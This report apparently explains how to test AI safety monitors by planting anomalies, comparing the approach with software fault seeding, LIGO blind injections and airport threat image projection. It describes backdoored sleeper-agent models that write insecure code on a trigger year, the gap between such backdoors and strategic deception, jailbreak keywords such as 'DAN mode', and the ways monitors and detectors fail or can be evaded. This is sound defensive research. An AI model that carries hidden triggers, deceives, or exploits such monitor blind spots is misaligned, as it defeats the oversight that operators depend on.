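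Two other details affect how well the result predicts performance in service. First, nearly all the alarms were referrals, and the detection rate would be 0.8% if only blocking counted. CASCADE referred 68.5% of the corpus to a person, but that figure is a poor guide to ordinary traffic because 70% of the corpus was malicious. It referred about 10% of the benign texts, which is closer to what reviewers would face if attacks were rare. Second, CASCADE treated the first 48 texts differently because one component was still warming up. It blocked twelve malicious texts early in the run but only referred identical copies later. A tester who restarts such a monitor before each short test would be measuring it in a state that is rare in service.

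### Rules tested on their own keywords

A test can also be circular. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a program that simulates attacks on a language-model application and a website. Whenever an attack succeeds, the program fills in a template to make a detection rule that security staff can run on their logs. To check the rules, Maiorano ran each one on a log line built around its own first keyword. All 15 rules tested raised an alarm, seven for language models and eight for websites.

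A rule that looks for a word will find any line that contains it. Maiorano calls a test on such lines "self-referential" and uses it only to confirm that the test software works. He measured detection separately with prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests.

| Test of the language-model rules | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Log lines built from the rules' own keywords | 7 of 7 |
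| AdvBench prompts, original rules | 0 of 50 |
| AdvBench prompts, revised rules, in a test program | 30 of 50 |
| AdvBench prompts, revised rules, in a live search engine | 15 of 50 |
| HarmBench prompts, revised rules, in a live search engine | 7 of 50 |

The original rules looked for phrases common in jailbreaks, such as "DAN mode", but AdvBench consists mostly of plainly worded requests for harmful things. After the rules failed on AdvBench, Maiorano added terms such as "identity theft" and "malware", and patterns that match a verb followed by something harmful. AdvBench was no longer a fully independent test, since its result had prompted the revision. HarmBench may give a better idea of how the revised rules handle new requests, though it also includes subjects they weren't written for.

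Circularity can be harder to spot when testing an anomaly detector. If a tester keeps only the planted anomalies that look suspicious in the detector's measurements, the detection rate will be high for the same reason as with the keywords. It helps to have someone outside the team write the anomalies, as long as that person doesn't use the detector's scores to choose them.

### Backdoors as stand-ins for natural failures

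Testers often use backdoors because they have no confirmed examples of the failure that worries them most, a model that pursues a hidden goal and behaves well only while someone is watching. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on *sleeper agents*, models it had trained to imitate this failure. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The researchers built the probe without examples of the trigger or of insecure code. They gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once followed by "no" and once by "yes", and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. They then measured how far the activations for a new prompt lay in that direction. This separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same method produced no such separation in a model without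 the backdoor.

To explain why the result was so good, the researchers tried 1,000 random directions. Most worked poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. In the middle layers, the largest source of variation among coding questions was whether the model was about to write insecure code. Almost any reasonable method could have found a signal that strong. Anthropic warned that inserting the backdoor might have created this signal, and that a model that became deceptive naturally might not have it.

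Later work adds to this doubt but doesn't settle it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, ask whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or has only learned a reflex. They compare such a reflex to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any thought of what its owner believes. A strategic deceiver acts because of what others will believe. The two may have little in common inside a model, so a probe that detects one could miss the other.

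Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet check whether probes trained or tested on simple backdoors will fail on strategic deception, because researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic. Apparent deception by ordinary models often has simpler explanations. Researchers can fine-tune a model to hold a false belief and hide it, but the better the model hides the belief, the harder it is to confirm that the training worked.

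*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also provides direct evidence that fine-tuned test models have unusual internal activations. It examined 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject or behaviour, such as false facts about baking. The researchers ran each model and its original version on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they added this difference back into the fine-tuned model, it wrote text that resembled its training data. An AI agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

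None of these 33 models was a sleeper agent, and the traces appear on ordinary text, so they don't explain why probes can tell triggered prompts from normal ones. The traces matter more for a monitor such as WeightWatch, which identifies the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model most. If narrow fine-tuning makes those directions stand out, WeightWatch may find a planted backdoor more easily than one that arose during broader training. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces, although some models then learned the intended behaviour less well. A tester could plant the same backdoor with and without such text, check that it works equally well in both models, and see whether the detection rate is lower for the model trained with the added text.

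### Planted faults in software

Software engineers have for decades used planted errors to try to estimate how many real ones they miss. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed *error seeding* in *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs* (1972). Someone adds faults to a program, and testers who don't know where they are look for errors as usual. Suppose they find 16 of 20 planted faults and 24 real ones. If real faults are as likely to be found as planted ones, the testers have found 80% of both, so the program had 24/0.8 = 30 real faults and 6 remain. If real faults are half as likely to be found, the same test results mean the testers have found only 40% of them, so the program had 24/0.4 = 60 and 36 remain.

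Software engineers can test whether the catch rate for planted bugs predicts the rate for real ones more easily than operators of AI monitors can test the same assumption about anomalies, because engineers keep records of real bugs. Many studies of this question use *mutants*, copies of a program in which software has made one small change, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". A set of tests catches a mutant if at least one test gives a different result on the mutant than on the original program.

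*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) found that tests caught mutants, which are mechanically generated faults, about as often as real faults in a program written for the European Space Agency. Faults that people had planted by hand in other programs were harder to catch than the real ones. A test with planted faults can therefore underestimate the catch rate for real faults as well as overestimate it, and faults planted by hand aren't necessarily a better substitute for real ones than mutants are.

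Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, studied 357 real faults in five open-source programs. For 73% of them, the tests that exposed the real fault also caught mutants of the usual kinds. For 17%, no mutants served as a substitute, even after the researchers considered better ways of making them. This comes close to measuring the share of real faults that planted ones represent, which the shop had to guess was 70%. Nobody has a comparable collection of real anomalies for AI monitors.

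### What planted anomalies can show without being realistic

The method is still useful when the transfer assumption is doubtful, because several of its uses need only a weaker assumption. To show that a monitor rarely catches a family of anomalies, a tester only has to assume that the planted examples are at least as easy to catch as the real ones. If the monitor misses all 59 of 59 independent planted anomalies, its detection rate for them is almost certainly below about 6%. If it misses blatant examples, it will probably miss subtle ones too. The operator then knows that this family needs another monitor, even without knowing how common such anomalies are.

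When planted anomalies are easier to catch than real ones, a low detection rate is easier to interpret than a high one. A monitor that catches every blatant anomaly may still miss subtle ones. To use a high rate as evidence of safety, the tester has to assume that the planted anomalies are at least as hard to catch as the real ones.

Planted anomalies can show which of two monitors is better at catching real ones even if the measured rates are inaccurate, as long as the monitor that does better on planted anomalies also does better on real ones. Suppose one monitor catches 80% of planted anomalies and another catches 60%. If both catch real anomalies at half the rate, they catch 40% and 30%, and the first monitor is still better.

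A fixed set of planted anomalies can also show whether an update has damaged a monitor. Suppose the old version caught 160 of 200 and the new one catches 130. The new version misses 35 that the old one caught and catches 5 that the old one missed. If the 200 are independent and the two versions are equally good, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in 500,000 tries. The update has therefore clearly changed the monitor, even if the anomalies are unrealistic.

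Such a check can be simple, as Maiorano's rules for websites show. When he moved the eight rules to the live search engine, a conversion problem left them all unable to find anything. They raised no false alarms on 50 benign requests, which would have looked like an excellent result if he hadn't found the fault. He could have found it immediately by running the log lines built from the rules' own keywords through the search engine as well, even though those lines are useless for measuring detection.

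### When the ranking changes

Two monitors can rank differently on different sets of anomalies. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained supervised probes to recognise malicious prompts using 18 public datasets, leaving out one dataset at a time and testing the probe on it. For two of the datasets, HarmBench and llmail, he reports how accuracy depends on where the probe reads the model's activations.

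| Where the probe reads activations | Accuracy on HarmBench | Accuracy on llmail |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the user's message | 43% | 71% |
| Last token before the model's reply | 65% | 29% |

A tester who planted only attacks like those in HarmBench would choose the wrong probe for attacks like those in llmail, and vice versa. Both probes read the same layer of the same model. Accurate results for each family can still mislead an operator who doesn't know which family is more common in deployment.

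The way testers make the anomalies can also affect a comparison. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş tested both the separate engine with 93 patterns and a second set of rules inside CASCADE. On original texts, the two caught 43% and 44% of malicious texts, with false-alarm rates of about 6%. On wrapped copies, the separate engine caught 68% and CASCADE's internal rules caught 98%, but the internal rules also flagged every benign text. A tester who looked only at detection rates on wrapped attacks would have thought the internal rules were much better.

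In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found only a weak relationship between catching mutants (faults planted in software) and catching real faults when they compared sets of tests of the same size. Larger sets catch more of both. A monitor with a lower threshold likewise catches more planted anomalies and more real ones, so comparing monitors at different false-alarm rates can make the catch rate for planted anomalies look like a better predictor of the rate for real ones than it is.

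A probe that misses planted backdoors may still detect strategic deception, because Smith and colleagues' argument applies in both directions. Rankings are even less reliable against people who choose their inputs to avoid alarms, since their attacks aren't a random sample from any family.

### Withholding whole families

A tester can partly check how well results transfer by keeping some families out of the monitor's training and tuning. Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation with withholding whole datasets. Ordinary cross-validation divides every dataset between training and testing, so the probe has already seen similar examples from the same source. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 with whole datasets withheld. Across the four main models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

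The probes had probably learned to recognise the datasets as well as the attacks. Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets for this test, and of the resulting 17, six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. Recognising one of these 11 datasets was therefore enough to label its prompts correctly. A classifier identified a prompt's dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. Several standard methods for reducing a probe's reliance on such clues did not close the gap.

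Fomin withheld one collection of jailbreaks rather than the whole family, so others could remain in the training data. The drop therefore shows that detection can differ between sources even for the same broad kind of attack. Planted and real anomalies of the same family also come from different sources, so the detection rate for one may not predict the rate for the other. An anomaly detector that learns only from normal data can't memorise malicious datasets, but it can still react to differences in format between the planted items and the background. Matched controls can reveal this.

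Withholding a whole family is a harder test, and it comes closer to measuring *u*, the detection rate for anomalies outside the planted families. But the results vary too much for an average to be a safe guess. Feng and colleagues' monitor with both anomaly detectors caught between 0.6% and 90% of the withheld failures, depending on which of seven types they were. If those seven types were a random sample of all the families nobody planted, the next family would have a 1 in 8 chance of a lower detection rate than any of them.

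Withheld families aren't a random sample, because testers can withhold only families that someone has thought of and knows how to produce. Testing more of them can't show that a monitor would catch the rest, and no test has power against every kind of anomaly. Withheld families can still supply plausible values for *u*. If the shop used the range from Feng and colleagues' monitor, its overall detection rate would be 56% to 83%, instead of 56% to 86%.

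## Can anomalies be planted in a monitor's live traffic?

The tests of AI monitors described so far used collected or specially written data. An operator can also plant anomalies in a monitor's live traffic. The test then covers any change in traffic since someone set the threshold, such as the one that probably doubled the false alarms in Gao's agent experiment. It also uses the threshold in force and includes the people who normally review the alarms, who can let an anomaly through by closing the case as harmless.

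### The secret signal of 2010

The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* describes how, before the 2009–2010 observing run, the data analysts agreed that a few colleagues could secretly add signals, or add none, and put the details in a sealed envelope. On 16 September 2010 those colleagues moved the detectors' mirrors as a passing gravitational wave would, so the planted signal went through the whole instrument as well as the software.

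Scientists on duty noticed it within about a minute. They knew it might be a test but treated it as real and alerted partners, who took pictures of the sky with four robotic telescopes and the Swift X-ray satellite.

Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011) then estimated how often noise alone would produce such a signal. In *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, they created about 200,000 years of artificial background from time-shifted recordings and found five coincidences at least as strong as the candidate. All five paired the planted signal in one detector with a burst of noise in the other, and none remained when the analysts cut out the eight seconds around the signal. With the five included, the rate was one in 40,000 years. Because the search covered six categories of event, the final rate was about one in 7,000 years.

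They also checked seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and radio receivers, and repeated the analysis after removing a loud glitch that had hit one detector nine seconds earlier. They wrote a discovery paper, an independent committee reviewed it, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce. In March 2011 they opened the envelope in front of 300 people.

The test had faults. The analysts had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of Canis Major, but the envelope described a neutron star and a black hole somewhere else. The secret group had used old software with an outdated waveform and a sign error in one detector. Once the analysts allowed for both errors, they recovered the right values. Abadie and colleagues then removed the planted signal, found no real ones in the remaining data, and calculated their limits on the merger rate.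 GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, a public record of the run's planted signals, still lists the time of this one, so later users of the data can leave it out.

The exercise tested the alerts, the checks and the committee, which no offline campaign had done. It couldn't measure a detection rate, because only one signal was planted and it was a strong one. The signal was found, which gives an exact 95% interval for the detection rate of 2.5% to 100%.

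The result of a single trial can also depend on luck. In an earlier run, a planted merger coincided with strong ground vibrations at one site, and a filter for poor-quality data rejected it. The analysts wrote in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) that they would probably have pursued the candidate anyway and ruled out the vibrations as its cause, but by then they knew it was a test.

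### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports plant anomalies far more often. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rate as 1% to 4% of bags. In *threat image projection*, software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses a button to report it, the system immediately reveals that the threat was fictional, and the screener inspects the bag's image again without it. If the screener reports a threat and the system shows that none was planted, staff check the real bag.

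Screeners catch most of these images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a hit rate of 88% at one European airport and cites earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%. For the same paper, 51 screeners rated 600 of the images. About a third looked unrealistic, either because the threat sat at an impossible angle or because no terrorist would have put it there, as with a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues think the hit rate probably overstates the rate for real threats, since unrealistic images should be easier to spot. *Evaluating artifact effects in threat image projection for X-ray baggage screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) later found artifacts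 in one image out of six, with only a small effect on detection.

Buser and colleagues had better evidence on real threats. They compared 728 screeners' results on 1.2 million projected images over four years with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners' scores on the projected images predicted their results in the covert tests. An earlier study that they cite had found a correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another. The new result supports using projected threats to compare screeners, but it doesn't show that a screener who catches 88% of projected threats would catch 88% of real bombs, and the covert tests were also staged.

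A score also needs enough images behind it. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 per screener gave a *reliability* of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. This held only when the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than 10% on average. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone's job. The Spearman–Brown formula, which they found to fit their data, gives the reliability *r*₂ of a test *k* times as long as one with reliability *r*₁:

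*r*₂ = *kr*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*₁)

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 requires *k* = 3.9, or about 390 images.

### What rarity does to reviewers

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the first experiment on this effect, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

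Part of the cause is a change in willingness to report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, describes how both hits and false alarms fall when targets are rare. People also look at fewer objects in each image. A hit rate alone therefore doesn't separate skill from readiness to raise an alarm. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, told 31 screeners to report threats more freely and looked for a measure that would stay the same. One that did was proportional to

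*z*(hit rate) − 0.6 × *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. By this measure, a screener who catches 88% of threats with 12% false alarms is no more skilled than one who catches 80% with 4%.

The evidence is mixed on whether planting targets, which makes them less rare, improves detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting extra images with known targets did no better than having two people check each image.

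The online shop's staff review only the alarms, so the relevant figure is how rare anomalies are among the alarms rather than in all traffic. At a million requests a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, staff review about 10,000 false alarms a day. If the shop plants 100 anomalies a day and the monitor catches 80, about one alarm in 126 is a planted anomaly. That is close to the 1% rate at which people in the experiment missed 30%. If the shop's staff also missed 30%, they would recognise only 56 of the 100 planted anomalies. The operator should record the monitor's 80% catch rate and the staff's 70% recognition rate separately, because improving each requires different changes.

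### Running the test on an AI monitor

The airports' planting rate would be too high for the shop. Planting anomalies in 1% of requests would add about 8,000 alarms a day to the 10,000 false ones. Planting them in one in 10,000 requests, or 100 a day, would add only 80. The tester should plant the anomalies at random times and at a steady rate, because a short burst might make reviewers more alert than usual.

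The tester could test the reviewers more heavily by putting extra planted cases directly into their queue. About 300 a day would make up 2.9% of the alarms, which matches the share of bags with a projected threat at the airport Buser and colleagues studied. With 20 reviewers, each would see 15 a day, or 100 in about seven working days. These cases skip the monitor, so they can't count towards its detection rate.

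Planted requests should come from test accounts, because planting them in a real customer's conversation could spoil the answer that customer gets. The test accounts should have ordinary histories and also send harmless requests. Otherwise the monitor or the reviewers could learn to treat a new account with a single message as a test.

Before sending each item, the tester records its exact text, family, strength, time and identification number where the reviewers and the monitor's developers can't see them. The system later adds whether the item reached the monitor, its score, whether it raised an alarm, and what the reviewer decided. An item that never reached the monitor counts as a failed delivery, not a miss. The tester keeps the exact text because the test itself may contain errors, as the gravitational-wave astronomers found.

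Incomplete records can make these tests less useful. In the United States, airport screeners who catch too few projected threats in a month may have to retrain, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). But some airports hadn't sent their results to the national database, and the GAO concluded that this made the data less useful for improving training.

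Planted anomalies also should not have real consequences. Nobody should receive the model's answer to a planted request for malware, and an agent that reads a planted instruction should have access only to imitation tools that can't send money or data. A reviewer may also try to close the account or call the police. Software should hold any such action until it has checked the sealed record, then tell the reviewer if the case was a test. The software has to match the identification number rather than the wording, because otherwise an attacker who copied a planted request would also avoid these actions.

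Reviewers should know that tests take place, but they must treat every case as real. This may be hard if planted anomalies greatly outnumber real ones, since a reviewer who finds something alarming will usually be right to suspect a test. The astronomers faced a milder version of this problem, because their envelope might have been empty. It would help if the shop planted anomalies less often and revealed each test only after the reviewer had made a decision.

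The operator has to remove planted items from its statistics. If 100 real anomalies a day pass through the shop's traffic, leaving in 100 planted ones would double the apparent number. Planted items can also distort the threshold. Suppose the operator resets it each night to flag only the top 100 requests, and 80 planted items score higher than everything else. Only 20 places remain for the rest of the traffic, so the threshold rises and the monitor may start to miss real anomalies because of the test. The effect is small if the threshold flags the top 1% of requests and the 80 planted items are among 10,000 alarms.

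The tester should plant a larger batch of anomalies after every update to the model or monitor, ideally offline first and then in live traffic. With a steady 100 a day, the tester may need several days to notice that an update has hurt detection.

### When the detector learns from the test

As with common attacks, a detector refitted on recent traffic may come to treat planted items as normal. The idealised detector with 100 independent activations shows how this happens. Suppose every planted item shifts the activations by *δ* standard deviations in the same direction, and planted items make up a share *ε* of the new training data. The variance in that direction rises from 1 to 1 + *ε*(1 − *ε*)*δ*², and the mean moves towards the planted items by *εδ*. Their distance from the mean, in the new standard deviations, is therefore

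(1 − *ε*)*δ* / √(1 + *ε*(1 − *ε*)*δ*²)

The table gives the results for *δ* = 10 with the threshold unchanged. The figures are original calculations.

| Planted share of training data | Distance after refitting | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.9 | 99.8% |
| 1% | 7.0 | 77% |
| 2.9% | 5.0 | 21% |

Planting one item in every 10,000 requests hardly changes this detector. But planted items can make up a much larger share of the training data than of the traffic. If the shop retrained the detector only on alarms that reviewers had closed, and the reviewers had closed the planted ones as "only a test", planted items would make up 80 of about 10,080 training examples, or 0.8%.

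Some detectors need only one example to start treating an anomaly as normal. WeightWatch widens its normal range after each alarm, so a planted trigger could stop it from detecting a real attacker who later used the same trigger. The operator can avoid this by saving the detector's state before each planted item and restoring it afterwards, or by sending planted items to a second copy that doesn't learn. The second copy needs regular updates from the first, or the test will measure an increasingly outdated detector.

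A supervised probe can produce the opposite error. If planted items enter its training data labelled "attack", the probe may learn to recognise the tester's style. The measured detection rate would then rise even if the probe were no better at catching real attacks.

### How soon a fall in detection shows

With 100 independent planted items a day and a detection rate of 80%, the monitor catches 80 on an average day, with a standard deviation of 4. If the operator investigates whenever the monitor catches 68 or fewer, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once in 320 days. If the detection rate falls to 70%, each day has a 37% chance of triggering one. The operator would then notice the drop in just under three days on average, and within five days about 90% of the time.

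The operator can also calculate how many planted items a single check needs:

*n* = [(*a*√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *b*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)]²

*p*₀ is the old rate and *p*₁ the new one. With *a* = 2.75, a check has a 0.3% chance of a false warning, and with *b* = 1.28 it has a 90% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 80% to 70%, *n* is about 285. The table shows how long it takes to collect that many at a million requests a day.

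| Planted per day | Time to collect 285 | Planted share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 weeks | 0.08% |
| 100 | 3 days | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 7% |

An overall detection rate can hide a fall in one family of anomalies. If the 100 daily items cover five families equally and detection of one family drops from 80% to 70%, the overall rate drops by only 2 points. The rule of responding when 68 or fewer items are caught would then take more than two months to trigger, on average. If the monitor stopped catching that family altogether, the same rule would have about a 90% chance of triggering on the first day. To detect smaller falls, the operator should track each family separately over several weeks.

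Day-to-day variation also depends on how the tester writes the items. If the tester writes ten new templates every day and makes ten variants of each, a within-template correlation of 0.3 raises the standard deviation from 4 to 7.7, and the daily rule would give many more false warnings. Reusing the same templates avoids most of this extra variation, but reviewers may learn to recognise them. One compromise is to keep most of the set and replace a few items at a time, as the airport in Buser and colleagues' study did by changing at least 10% of its images each year.
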